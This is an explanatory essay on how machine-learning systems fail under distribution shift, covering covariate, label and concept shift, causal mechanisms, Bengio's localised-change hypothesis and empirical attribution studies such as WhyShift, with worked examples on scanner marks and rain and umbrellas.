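# How learners cope with distribution shift: localised change, causal structure and meta-learning

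## What is distribution shift, and why do standard learners fail under it?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning system learned from and the data it receives in use. "Distribution" here means how often each combination of input and outcome occurs. For example, a hospital may install a program that learned from another hospital's scans, or spammers may rewrite their messages until a filter no longer catches them. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of a shop's recommender that keeps offering Santa hats long after Christmas. The program stays the same while the data changes, and its accuracy can fall a long way, sometimes below that of a coin toss.

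To handle distribution shift, some researchers look for predictors that rely only on relations that hold in every environment, while others train learners to adapt quickly once the data have changed. Both groups borrow from the study of cause and effect. Knowing where a change in the data came from may show how much of what a learner has already learned still applies.

### Ordinary training and its assumption

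A supervised learner receives examples, each made of an input X (a scan, say) and a label Y (the diagnosis), and has to produce a predictor f that gives the right label for new inputs. A loss function scores each mistake. What matters in the end is the average loss over everything the predictor will meet, its true risk:

R(f) = E[loss(Y, f(X))]

Nobody can compute that, because nobody has all the data. Ordinary training instead minimises the average loss over the n examples at hand:

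(1/n) Σ loss(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))

Statisticians call this average the empirical risk, hence the technical name, empirical risk minimisation (ERM).

Training error can safely stand in for error on future examples if the training and future examples are independent draws from the same distribution (the "i.i.d." assumption, for independent and identically distributed). *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) cites theorems showing that suitable learners, given enough such data, converge on the lowest achievable risk for that distribution, but the theorems don't cover any other distribution.

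Common practice hides this problem because developers usually shuffle their data before setting part aside for testing, which makes the test data match the training data. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, give the example of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The original samples came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST mixed the writers so that the training and test data would look alike. The mixing also discarded the record of what varied from writer to writer, which one would want before giving the program to a new writer. The same practice causes problems in medicine. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, warn that accuracy on a laboratory's own test set often fails to represent accuracy on clinical data.

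### Three kinds of shift

The joint distribution of inputs and labels, P(X, Y), can be factored as P(X) P(Y | X) or as P(Y) P(X | Y). Researchers usually classify shifts by which factor changes.

In *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs changes but the relation of label to input, P(Y | X), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives a simple example of a vision model that is trained on daytime images and then has to work at night. The correct label for a pedestrian is the same, but the brightness and contrast are unlike anything in the training set.

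In *label shift*, the frequencies of the labels change, but the inputs within each label follow the same pattern as before. For example, an illness may become rarer while those who have it show the same symptoms. This changes how likely each label is for a given input. Suppose a symptom appears in 75% of sick patients and 25% of healthy ones. A patient with the symptom has a 75% chance of being sick if half of all patients are sick, but only a 25% chance if one in ten is.

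In *concept shift*, the relation P(Y | X) changes. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of soft drinks in the United States, where the same drink has different names in different regions. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of large, broadly trained models, uses the same three headings.

In practice, several kinds of shift usually occur together. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* describes a model that performed worse on data from outside its home institution. In the test set from Duke University, 36 of 78 cases were malignant, compared with 27 of 103 at Emory University and 447 of 449 in a dataset from the company iCAD. This is a large label shift, but Emory's patients were also younger than Duke's and iCAD's were older, so the drop in performance can't be attributed to label frequencies alone.

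### A worked example: the scanner mark

In a hypothetical hospital, half the patients have a certain disease. A medical sign appears in the images of 75% of sick patients and 25% of healthy ones, so it agrees with the diagnosis in 75% of cases. These rates are the same at every hospital. Images from an older scanner also have a small mark in one corner. Staff happen to send most of the sick patients to that scanner, and the mark agrees with the diagnosis in 90% of cases. At a new hospital, the older scanner is used mostly for healthy people who come for check-ups, and the mark agrees with the diagnosis in only 10% of cases. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the sign and the mark are independent.

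Per 1,000 patients, the counts come out as follows.

| Sign | Mark | Training hospital | New hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 675 | 75 |
| right | wrong | 75 | 675 |
| wrong | right | 225 | 25 |
| wrong | wrong | 25 | 225 |

The sign and the mark point to different diagnoses in 300 of the 1,000 training cases, and the mark is right in 225 of those. This 3 to 1 ratio is the mark's odds of being right, 9 to 1, divided by the sign's, 3 to 1. The best predictor on the training distribution therefore follows the mark when the two disagree. When they agree, both give the same answer, so the predictor's answer always matches the mark. It scores 90% at the training hospital and 10% at the new one, whereas a predictor that used only the sign would score 75% at both.

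More data from the training hospital would not help. Ordinary training favours the rule that predicts best at that hospital, which is to follow the mark, so a model trained on a million more of its patients would still follow it. A held-out test set from the same hospital would not reveal the problem, because the model would score 90% on it.

Arjovsky and colleagues ran nearly this experiment with pictures. They split MNIST digits into low (0 to 4) and high (5 to 9) and flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so that the shape of the digit could predict the label only 75% of the time. Then they coloured each digit red or green. Colour agreed with the label in 80% of cases in one training environment (a setting with its own data distribution), in 90% in the other, and in 10% at test. An ordinarily trained network got 87.4% right in training and 17.1% at test. The same kind of network, shown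 only grey images, got 73.0% at test. The setup is artificial, with percentages chosen so that colour would predict the label better than shape during training. The experiment establishes that the failure follows from the training objective, but it doesn't measure how often such misleading correlations occur in natural data.

### What goes wrong

The scanner mark is an *unstable feature*, an input whose relation to the label changes between environments. Such features are easy to pick up by accident. Dive into Deep Learning describes a start-up developing a blood test for a disease of older men. It had plenty of samples from patients but few from healthy men of that age, so it collected blood from healthy university students. A classifier could tell the two groups apart almost perfectly by age, hormone levels, diet or alcohol, but would have been of little use on real patients. In such cases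 a learner could in principle do better, because there is also a stable relation to learn, but nothing in ordinary training favours it.

A predictor can also fail without relying on any unstable feature, because it had too little training data in the regions where the new data are concentrated. For example, the relation the daytime vision model needs has not changed, but the model saw too few dark pictures to learn that part of it. Chen and Xia (2026) formalise the extreme case in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*: where the training distribution has no mass, any value of P(Y | X) fits the data equally well.

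If the training data are merely sparse in the right places, a standard correction is to give each training example the weight

P_new(x) / P_train(x)

so that the rare examples which resemble the new data count for more. Developers can estimate the ratio from unlabelled new inputs. It becomes infinite for an input that training could never have produced, and there the method stops working.

In other cases, the relation to be learned really does differ between environments. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studies tasks such as judging whether a sentence is offensive, on which people honestly disagree. Suppose that 90% of one group of readers would call a given sentence offensive, that 10% of another group would, and that the groups are equally large. However it uses the sentence, a predictor that sees nothing else will be wrong half the time. One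 that is also given the reader's group can be wrong only 10% of the time. The paper proves that ignoring the environment, here the reader's group, raises the error rate by at least the average margin of confidence in cases where the informed and uninformed predictors disagree, multiplied by how often they disagree. In this example the margin is 0.8 and they disagree half the time, which gives exactly the 40-point difference in error.

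These causes are hard to tell apart in practice. Chen and Xia show that the error on new data is at most the training error plus one term for the shift in inputs and another for the shift in the relation between inputs and outputs, each multiplied by a constant that reflects how sharply the loss or the predictor can vary. They applied this bound to data from a public contest on the heat stability of enzymes, which covered 9,000 mutations from 180 enzyme families. Thousands of entrants had struggled to make predictions for unseen families. When Chen and Xia trained a small network on 60 families and tested it on the other 120, the relation term was large, and they attribute the entrants' poor predictions to this shift.

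That is probably right as a description, but their estimate counts some label noise as shift. A changed relation between the 20 measured features and stability also does not imply that the chemistry differs between families, since a relevant variable missing from the 20 would look the same. The scanner example also depends on which variables are included. The probability of disease given both the sign and the scanner mark differs between the hospitals, so the case counts as concept shift, but the probability given the sign alone is the same in both.

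### Why some assumption is unavoidable

No learner, however good, can cope with every possible change. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of cats and dogs swapping labels overnight while the pictures stay the same. Until new labels arrive, a learner has no way to tell whether the swap has happened. A predictor that was right 95% of the time before the swap would be right only 5% of the time after it.

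Even when the labelling rule stays the same, training data alone do not determine the labels of unseen inputs. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proves this by counting. With n possible inputs and k possible labels, there are kⁿ possible labelling rules. Training on m inputs leaves k^(n−m) rules that fit perfectly, and these are split equally among the k labels at each unseen input. With ten inputs and two labels, for example, there are 1,024 rules. Seven training examples leave eight, of which four assign yes and four assign no to any given unseen input. A learner that favours one label over the other must therefore rely on something besides the data.

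Restricting a learner to a few sensible rules helps when training and test data come from the same distribution, but it is not enough under shift. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* that however small the set of candidate rules and however large the training set, some split between training and test inputs makes the learner fail on some rule. For example, if two rules agree on all sums of numbers with up to five digits but differ at six, no quantity of five-digit sums will distinguish them. The proof uses a strict standard of success, in which the learner must recover the rule exactly on every input, but the paper adds that tolerating some error does not by itself remove the difficulty. A guarantee still needs an assumption about how the inputs seen in training relate to the unseen ones.

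A plausible assumption is not always enough. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) examines learners that have labelled training data and unlabelled new data. It shows that the covariate-shift assumption, that P(Y | X) is unchanged, does not guarantee success unless the two input distributions are also similar and some available predictor does well on both. Reweighting is not a general solution either. The paper constructs pairs of tasks that look identical to the learner, where reweighting greatly improves the result in one and ruins it in the other.

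### Causal graphs, mechanisms and interventions

One family of assumptions starts from how the data arise. Castro and colleagues define a variable A as a *direct cause* of B if forcing A to different values changes the likelihood of B while all else stays constant. Open umbrellas are good evidence of rain but do not cause it, since closing them does not stop the rain, as Schölkopf and colleagues remark. A *causal graph* has a point for every variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, with no loops. In the scanner example, one arrow runs from disease to sign and another from disease to mark.

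The process that produces a variable from its direct causes is its *mechanism*, written P(variable | its direct causes). If the graph omits no common cause of its variables, the joint distribution is the product of all the mechanisms, the *causal factorisation*:

P(X1, …, Xd) = ∏ P(Xj | direct causes of Xj)

For the scanner this gives P(disease) × P(sign | disease) × P(mark | disease).

An *intervention* is a change to one or more mechanisms. A hard intervention fixes a variable's value. If a technician set every machine to print the mark, the predictor from the training hospital would classify every patient as sick and be right half the time. A soft intervention changes a variable's conditional distribution. For example, the new hospital assigns patients to machines differently, so the share of sick patients with a mark falls from 90% to 10%. An intervention doesn't have to be deliberate,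 so a drift in people's tastes also counts.

The same joint distribution can be factorised in other, equally valid ways, such as P(mark) × P(sign | mark) × P(disease | sign, mark). But between the two hospitals, only one factor of the causal version changes, P(mark | disease), while two of the three factors change in this version. The share of marked images that also show the sign falls from 70% to 30%, and the probability of disease given both falls from 96% to 25%. Schölkopf and colleagues make the same point using the altitude and temperature of weather stations. Austria and Switzerland differ in how high their stations stand, but the physics by which altitude lowers temperature is nearly the same in both, so P(temperature | altitude) carries over and P(altitude | temperature) does not.

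The causal direction between input and label also suggests which kind of shift to expect. Covariate shift is the natural assumption when the input causes the label, and label shift when the label causes the input. For medical images, Castro and colleagues suggest asking whether digitally editing the image could have changed the label. A doctor's outline of a tumour would change, so the image causes the label. A biopsy result would not change, because the disease came first and shaped the image.

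The localised-change hypothesis is that real changes usually affect only a few mechanisms. This is a further claim about the world, and it does not follow from the points above. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposed a version in 2019, but the idea is older. Schölkopf and colleagues list earlier forms and name Herbert Simon's criterion, that causal structure stays the same while background conditions change, as a precursor.

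### Two different aims

One possible aim under distribution shift is to find a predictor that needs no adaptation. Arjovsky and colleagues express this as choosing f to minimise the largest risk R_e(f) over all environments e that might occur. In the scanner example, the best such predictor uses only the sign and has 75% accuracy. No predictor is guaranteed to do better if the mark's relationship to the label can change arbitrarily, because at one possible hospital the marks are random and only the sign is informative.

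The other aim is a learner that adapts quickly. If it gets 20 labelled patients from the new hospital, the mark will agree with the diagnosis in about two of them, compared with the 18 it would expect from the old hospital. It can then read the mark in reverse and reach 90% accuracy, well above the safe predictor, after relearning one mechanism and keeping the other two. Schölkopf and colleagues expect that, in general, a learner whose parts correspond to mechanisms should need fewer examples, because most parts can stay as they are. The drawback is that the learner predicts badly until the new examples arrive. Where the relation differs between environments, as with the two groups of readers, a learner needs some information about the new environment to do well.

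A learner can sometimes adapt without labels, but it still needs assumptions about what has changed. The sign and the mark point to the same diagnosis in 70% of images at the training hospital and in 30% at the new one, and both rates can be measured without knowing any diagnoses. If the sign has kept its meaning, the mark's relationship to the diagnosis must have reversed. But if the mark still agreed with the diagnosis in 90% of cases and the sign now agreed in only 25%, the sign and the mark would also point to the same diagnosis in 30% of images. The best predictor under one explanation would be wrong in 90% of cases under the other.

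## Why expect changes in the world to be localised?

In *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning*, a keynote at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Bengio (2019) proposed replacing the assumption that data are identically distributed with the hypothesis that a change in distribution comes from an intervention on a few causes or mechanisms. A learner with the right model of the world would then only have to infer a few new values or relearn a few mechanisms. Psychologists call fast, intuitive thinking System 1 and slow, deliberate thinking System 2. Bengio linked the hypothesis to System 2 because people tend to rely on deliberate thinking in unfamiliar situations.

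Two months earlier, *Towards compositional understanding of the world by deep learning* (Bengio, 2019) had called much the same idea the "small change hypothesis". The name is a little misleading, because a local change can have large effects. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (Goyal and Bengio, 2020) gives the example of someone locking a few doors in a labyrinth. Only the doors have changed, but the best way out may now be completely different.

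### Older ideas about autonomous mechanisms

Bengio presented the hypothesis as an extension of the principle of *independent causal mechanisms*. Under this principle, as Schölkopf and colleagues state it, changing one mechanism does not change the others. When someone walks round a chair, for instance, the viewpoint changes but the chair and the lighting do not. Knowing one mechanism also does not help to work out another. They make this second condition precise in terms of data compression, where the shortest joint description of two independent mechanisms is no shorter than their shortest separate descriptions combined. The variables themselves can still be strongly correlated, as rain and umbrellas are.

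Economists had a similar idea much earlier. Ragnar Frisch put the "autonomy" of economic relations at the centre of his thinking, and Haavelmo (1944), in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, brought it into mainstream econometrics. Schölkopf and colleagues credit Haavelmo with the assumption that changing one equation in a model leaves the others intact. For example, a fuel tax changes how sellers set pump prices. If drivers' response to a given price is autonomous, economists can still use their estimate of it from before the tax. Participants in the *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* later discussed what would stay the same under a new economic regime, and Tjalling Koopmans drew attention to the autonomy of each equation in a system.

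Schölkopf and colleagues present the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, their version of localised change, as a consequence of independent mechanisms, but it also needs the premise that mechanisms rarely change. Suppose ten mechanisms change independently of each other. If each has a 10% chance of changing between two environments, two or fewer will change in 93% of cases. If each has a 90% chance, nine will change on average, even though the mechanisms are still independent. *Detecting and Measuring Confounding Using Causal Mechanism Shifts* (2024) accordingly lists independence and sparsity as separate assumptions.

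### Rain and umbrellas

An example with two variables shows why a local change would be useful. Suppose it rains on 20% of days in a town's dry season and on 60% of days in its wet season. In both seasons, a neighbour carries an umbrella on 90% of rainy days and 10% of dry ones. Rain causes the neighbour to carry the umbrella, so the causal factorisation is P(rain) × P(umbrella | rain). The reverse factorisation, P(umbrella) × P(rain | umbrella), can be calculated from the same numbers. In the dry season, for example, P(umbrella) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, and P(rain | umbrella) = 0.18 / 0.26 = 0.69.

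| Factorisation | Quantity | Dry season | Wet season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | P(rain) | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Causal | P(umbrella given rain) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Causal | P(umbrella given no rain) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Reverse | P(umbrella) | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| Reverse | P(rain given umbrella) | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Reverse | P(rain given no umbrella) | 0.03 | 0.14 |

Each factorisation has three numbers and describes the dry season perfectly. When the wet season comes, one number changes in the causal version and all three change in the reverse version. The same happens if the weather stays dry but the neighbour buys a raincoat and carries the umbrella on only 50% of rainy days. The reverse numbers then become 0.18, 0.56 and 0.12. Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf (2022), in *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis*, prove that this pattern holds generally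 for two variables, as long as no effects cancel exactly.

The causal version also needs less new data for relearning. Suppose a learner has watched 20 days of the wet season and wants to know how likely rain is when the neighbour has no umbrella. With the causal version, it counts the rainy days, about 12 of the 20, and combines this new P(rain) with the two old numbers. With the reverse version, it can use only the eight or so days without an umbrella, of which perhaps one was rainy. The standard error is about 0.06 with the causal version and 0.12 with the reverse version, so the reverse version would need four to five times as many days to be as accurate. This advantage holds only if the neighbour's habits have not changed.

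### Arguments for the hypothesis

Bengio's keynote appeals to the physical fact that an action happens at a particular place and time. Goyal and Bengio infer that an action can directly affect very few high-level variables, and that its other effects follow from changes in those. Bengio's later lecture, *From Conscious Processing to System 2 Deep Learning* (2021), gives the example of dropping a phone, which directly changes one attribute of one object but may have further effects downstream.

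However, the abstract of the NeurIPS keynote *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning* refers to changes localised in "concept space" as well as in time and space, and physics does not guarantee localisation in concept space. A tax law signed in one place on one day can change how millions of households and firms behave. This change is local in concept space only if the model has a variable for the tax rate and already represents how people respond to it.

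Goyal and Bengio also argue from language. People can often explain a change in a single sentence, such as "the bridge is closed", and Goyal and Bengio call this a very strong clue that only a few variables or mechanisms have changed. When existing words are not enough, people coin new ones. In Goyal and Bengio's account, a new word stands for a new hidden variable, and the change becomes easy to explain once people understand the word.

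Being able to describe a change in a short sentence is weaker evidence that the change is localised than it may seem. People may be more likely to notice and discuss changes that are easy to describe. A short sentence can also convey a great deal to a listener who already knows a lot. "She moved to Japan" states only the cause of the change, but the listener can infer that she will have to learn a new language, new traffic rules and new shops.

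The third argument, which Bengio made in the keynote, is that a learner needs only a few examples to adapt to a local change if it represents the world in the right variables, because it then has to account for only a few bits of new information. Suppose a model has 100 mechanisms and it takes 10 bits to describe a new version of any one of them. If all of them change, the learner needs 1,000 bits. If only two change, it needs 20 bits for the new versions and about 12 more to specify which two, since there are 4,950 possible pairs.

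This works only if the learner's parts match the mechanisms. In the Peking lecture, Bengio pointed out that in a standard neural network every parameter contributes to every relationship, so a local change in the world can require changes throughout the network. Goyal and Bengio therefore want learners to store as much knowledge as possible in stable parts, which can take a lifetime of data to learn, and to leave little for the parts that must adapt quickly.

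The counting argument is sound if few mechanisms change, but the number of bits does not determine how many examples the learner needs, because some examples carry no information about the change. Suppose the neighbour's habits on rainy days change in a desert town where it rains on one day in a hundred. There is an 82% chance that the next 20 days will include no rain, in which case the learner will find out nothing about the change.

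### Three versions of the claim

Published versions of the hypothesis differ a good deal in strength. Goyal and Bengio make the strongest claim. They propose that most changes require modifying only one or a few variables or mechanisms, provided the description uses the right "semantic" variables, roughly those that people have words for. Schölkopf and colleagues more cautiously propose that small changes in distribution tend to be sparse or local in the causal factorisation, and should usually not affect all the factors at once. They do not specify how small a change must be.

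Perry and colleagues turn the idea into a formal condition. If there are d mechanisms and I is the set that has changed in a given environment, they assume that

0 < |I| < d

so at least one mechanism changes but not all of them do. This version permits no exceptions, but it is very permissive about numbers.

| Version | Which changes it covers | How many of ten mechanisms change |
|---|---|---|
| Goyal and Bengio | most changes | one or a few |
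| Schölkopf and colleagues | small changes | usually not all ten |
| Perry and colleagues | every environment studied | one to nine |

Perry and colleagues count changes from a shared baseline, so two environments that each differ from it in five mechanisms could differ from each other in as many as ten. In data on 11 proteins, they found about 8.9 changes per pair of environments, which they describe as relatively high but consistent with the assumption that changes are localised.

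These differences matter because the counting argument works only for the strongest version. *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024) describes sparse shifts as changes to a strict subset of the mechanisms, meaning any number short of all, and presents efficient adaptation as a main advantage of causal models. But 99 out of 100 mechanisms is also a strict subset, and a learner that has to relearn 99 has almost as much to learn as one starting from scratch. The weaker condition is still useful for working out which variable causes which, since even one unchanged mechanism can help to distinguish a causal factorisation from a reversed one. Evidence that some mechanisms stay the same therefore supports Perry and colleagues' version but doesn't show that a learner could adapt from a few examples.

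### Does locality depend on the description?

Whether a change is localised depends on the variables used to describe it. Switching on a lamp changes nearly every pixel in a camera's image, but only one variable in a description that includes the lamp. The choice of variables can also make the hypothesis that changes are localised trivially true. Suppose a model of patient records includes a variable for the hospital and allows it to influence every other variable. Moving from one hospital to another then changes only that variable, however different the hospitals are. But the model is no easier to learn, because it needs a separate set of probabilities for each hospital. Until someone specifies the variables, almost no observation could refute the hypothesis.

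Perry and colleagues acknowledge that sparsity is hard to verify and call it a hypothesis about causal systems, "not a fact". They picture a range of descriptions, from the microscopic laws of physics, which never change, to models that leave out so many causes that every mechanism changes. They suggest that somewhere between the two there are descriptions in which only a few changes are large enough to detect. This is plausible, but it doesn't establish that such a description exists for a given problem or that a learner could find it.

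Goyal and Bengio use this dependence to guide learning. They want a learner to search for variables that make changes local, and they suggest looking for variables that an agent can control one at a time. A dimmer switch, for instance, controls the brightness of a room without moving the furniture. The hypothesis then serves as a criterion for choosing a description, and researchers can test the result by choosing the variables in some environments and counting how many mechanisms change in other environments. If few change, the description has captured real structure.

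### Missing causes

Even a sensible set of variables may omit an important cause, which can make a local change look widespread. Suppose traffic jams occur on 70% of rainy days and 20% of dry days, whether or not the neighbour carries an umbrella. A dataset records umbrellas and jams but not rain. When the wet season arrives, umbrellas increase from 26% of days to 58%, and jams from 30% to 50%. Adding an arrow from umbrellas to jams would not localise the change, because the share of umbrella days with a jam also rises, from 55% to 67%. Every factor in the model is now wrong, although only the weather has changed.

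Nanavati, Vreeken and Kaltenpoth (2026), in *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts*, analyse this problem in general. In their simplest example, an observed variable X depends on an observed cause W and a hidden cause Z:

X = αZ + γW + noise

If the average of Z rises from 0 to δ, the expected value of X for a given W rises from γW to αδ + γW. The relation between X and W seems to have changed, although the equation is the same. Any other variable that depends directly on Z generally shifts at the same time.

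Nanavati and colleagues find a different pattern when the change is in how cases enter the dataset. Suppose a hospital admits only patients whose illness is severe enough, and severity depends on age. If the hospital raises its threshold, the severity of illness among admitted patients of a given age will change, and so will the ages of admitted patients, even though neither ageing nor the disease has changed. The researchers prove that, apart from exceptional cases, a change in a single hidden selection rule shifts every observed variable causally upstream of it, whereas a change in a single hidden common cause shifts only its direct effects.

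This lets defenders of the hypothesis reply that if several mechanisms always seem to change together, a variable is probably missing. Nanavati and colleagues' method uses this idea to find hidden variables by looking for groups of variables that shift in the same environments. But it assumes that the true mechanisms, including the hidden ones, change independently and infrequently, so it would report a hidden variable even if two mechanisms really did tend to change together. The method can help find missing causes if the hypothesis is true, but its results can't show that the hypothesis is true.

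### Shocks that change many things at once

Wars, pandemics and migration seem to alter many mechanisms together. Goyal and Bengio partly concede this. They distinguish changes caused by agents' interventions from those that arise because a learner's surroundings have not settled into a stable pattern, as when someone moves to another country or learns a new video game. They say that locality follows automatically only for interventions. But the two groups overlap, since moving abroad is also an agent's action. Schölkopf and colleagues' version avoids this difficulty by covering only small changes, but people often most need a learner to cope with large ones.

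A defender could answer that a big shock still starts with one change. A pandemic starts with a new virus, and the changes in travel, work and shopping follow from it. If the model had a variable for the amount of infection, the mechanisms would stay the same and only that variable would have a new value. This shortens the description, but it saves examples only if the learner already knows how travel, work and shopping respond to a high level of infection. Earlier data wouldn't show this, so the learner would have to discover each response separately.

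Another possible reply is that changes accumulate between observations. Suppose a system has 20 mechanisms and one of them, chosen at random, changes each month. A learner that updates every month has one mechanism to relearn, while a learner that updates after two years has about 14. This would make localised change more plausible for a robot that observes its surroundings continuously than for a medical model that moves between two hospitals with decades of separate history.

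A learner can also treat the hypothesis as a preference that data can override. *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (2026), which applies its method to social surveys, gives each mechanism its own probability of changing in a new environment. The model initially assigns low values to these probabilities and revises them as data arrive. If many mechanisms have changed, such a learner will need more examples to detect this, but it can eventually correct itself, unlike one that treats locality as a fixed rule.

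## Are shifts in real data localised?

To test the localised-change hypothesis, researchers must work out which mechanisms differ between two real datasets. Few studies count the changed mechanisms directly. Most measure how much each mechanism or group of mechanisms contributes to a change in some average or in a model's accuracy, which is only indirect evidence about how many mechanisms changed.

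### Swapping mechanisms one at a time

*Why did the distribution change?* (Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for analysts who already have a causal graph. The analyst estimates each mechanism from the old data and again from the new data. The analyst then starts with the old model, replaces the mechanisms one at a time with their new versions, and records how much the quantity of interest changes at each step.

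Suppose that, in the umbrella example, the wet season arrives and the neighbour buys a raincoat at the same time. The chance of rain rises from 20% to 60%, and umbrella use falls from 90% to 50% on rainy days but stays at 10% on dry ones. Overall, the neighbour goes from carrying an umbrella on 26% of days to carrying one on 34%. The amount each change contributes to this 8-point rise depends on which one the analyst swaps in first.

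| Order | Effect of the weather | Effect of the raincoat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather first | +32 (26% to 58%) | −24 (58% to 34%) | +8 |
| Raincoat first | +16 (18% to 34%) | −8 (26% to 18%) | +8 |
| Average | +24 | −16 | +8 |

The order matters because the raincoat makes more difference when it rains more often. Budhathoki and colleagues therefore average over all possible orders, a solution that game theorists call the Shapley value. With n mechanisms, the contribution of mechanism j is

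φⱼ = Σ [|T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n!] × [v(T ∪ {j}) − v(T)]

Here v(T) is the quantity of interest after the analyst swaps the mechanisms in the set T, and the sum runs over every set T that leaves out j. The contributions always add up to the total change. In the example, the overall change is small because two large changes partly cancel.

The answer also depends on the graph. If the analyst had drawn the arrow the wrong way, from umbrella to rain, the method would attribute all 8 points to the neighbour's habits and none to the weather, because nothing in that graph influences umbrellas. Budhathoki and colleagues acknowledge that data alone may not determine the graph, in which case data alone cannot determine the contributions either.

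Two samples also give slightly different estimates of a mechanism even when it hasn't changed. To avoid mistaking this noise for a shift, the researchers test whether knowing which dataset a case came from helps to predict a variable once its direct causes are known. If it doesn't, they treat the mechanism as unchanged. But the test can easily miss a real change. If the neighbour's umbrella use on rainy days fell from 90% to 80%, a standard test at the 5% level with 50 rainy days from each season would miss the change about 70% of the time.

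Small datasets can make shifts look more localised than they are. Very large ones have the opposite effect, because the test detects even trivial changes. Budhathoki and colleagues remark that mechanisms are always changing in large systems such as supply chains, so they measure how much each mechanism contributes to the shift.

### The income gap between men and women

The same paper applies the method to US census records from 1994, comparing men with women instead of one period with another. After removing incomplete records, the researchers had data on 30,718 people. Their graph had arrows from education to occupation and from both to income, which the data recorded only as above or below $50,000. A causal discovery algorithm found the links, and the researchers chose their directions using background knowledge.

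The gap came mainly from P(occupation | education). Men and women with the same level of education tended to work in different occupations. The other two mechanisms, P(education) and P(income | education, occupation), contributed almost nothing.

This difference looks localised, since only one of the three mechanisms appears responsible. However, the analysis included people's level of education but not the subject they studied, and the researchers note that men and women tend to study different subjects. If the graph included subject, some or all of the difference might be attributed to the choice of subject instead of the choice of occupation. A contribution near zero also doesn't prove that a mechanism is the same for both groups. If women earned less than men in some occupations and more in others, the effects on the average could cancel out.

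### Splitting a loss of accuracy

People who run a predictive model usually want to know why its accuracy fell. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) uses the same averaging to attribute a change in a model's loss to mechanisms, so the result depends on the model as well as the data. In the scanner example, the change in P(mark | disease) accounts for the whole loss for the ordinarily trained predictor, but contributes nothing for a predictor that uses only the medical sign. The method therefore misses any changed mechanism that doesn't affect the model's loss.

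Without a causal graph, researchers often split a model's performance loss into only two parts, one due to changes in the inputs and one due to changes in how the label depends on them. Economists have long split disparities between groups in a similar way, using the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition. According to *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024), earlier methods that were more detailed needed the true causal graph or other strong assumptions about the shift.

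Even the two-part split has a difficulty, because the relation can be compared only for inputs that occur in both datasets. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) solves this with a shared distribution S, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both. If R(x) is the model's average loss on input x, the part due to the changed relation is

E_S[R_new(X) − R_old(X)]

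The rest of the loss comes from moving from the old inputs to the shared ones, and from the shared ones to the new.

### The WhyShift study of tabular data

Liu, Wang and colleagues used this decomposition in WhyShift, a set of tests presented in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023). Using five datasets, three from the US Census Bureau and two on traffic, they trained models on data from one place or year for use in another. Six of their examples show how much the results vary.

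| Trained on → used on | Prediction | Fall in accuracy (points) | Share due to changed relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| California → Puerto Rico | income above $50,000 | 10.3 | 89% |
| Mississippi → Hawaii | recent change of address | 8.3 | 82% |
| New York City → Bogotá | taxi ride over 30 minutes | 16.1 | 100% |
| Nebraska → Louisiana | public health insurance | 16.5 | 62% |
| California → Oregon | severe road accident | 21.6 | 60% |
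| New York, 2010 → 2017 | public health insurance | 6.4 | 13% |

The study reports 169 pairs in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. The changed relation was the main reason in at least 80% of them (the paper gives 80% in one place and 87.2% in another). The choice of comparison matters, though. In comparisons between demographic groups in older benchmark datasets, a model trained on the largest group did nearly as well on the smallest group as a model trained for that group.

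We cannot tell from these figures how many mechanisms changed. P(Y | X) is a mechanism only if the inputs are exactly the direct causes of the label. Otherwise, a change in one other mechanism can alter it, as the change in P(mark | disease) did in the scanner example. Liu and colleagues suspect that changes in P(Y | X) are so common in tabular data because variables are missing.

They tested this idea on the income model. The relation between inputs and income differed most between California and Puerto Rico for college-educated people in fields such as business and education, where language skills might matter. When they added a census variable for English proficiency, the drop in accuracy shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1.

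One omitted variable accounted for most of what looked like a changed relation, as defenders of the localised-change hypothesis would predict. But the researchers chose the variable after examining data from Puerto Rico, and including it did not significantly improve the California model's accuracy in South Dakota. The better accuracy in Puerto Rico also does not prove that language caused the difference in incomes. Californians with little English may earn less for other reasons, such as having arrived recently, and a model that had learned this correlation could still do better in Puerto Rico.

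Later work confirms the main pattern. The 2025 revision of *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) expanded the tests to eight datasets and 172 pairs, and changed relations between inputs and labels were still the most common kind of shift. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues) examined 7,650 pairs from three tabular datasets and reached the same conclusion. It contrasts tables with images, where changed inputs dominate. A picture usually contains everything needed to label it, whereas a row in a table often omits important causes.

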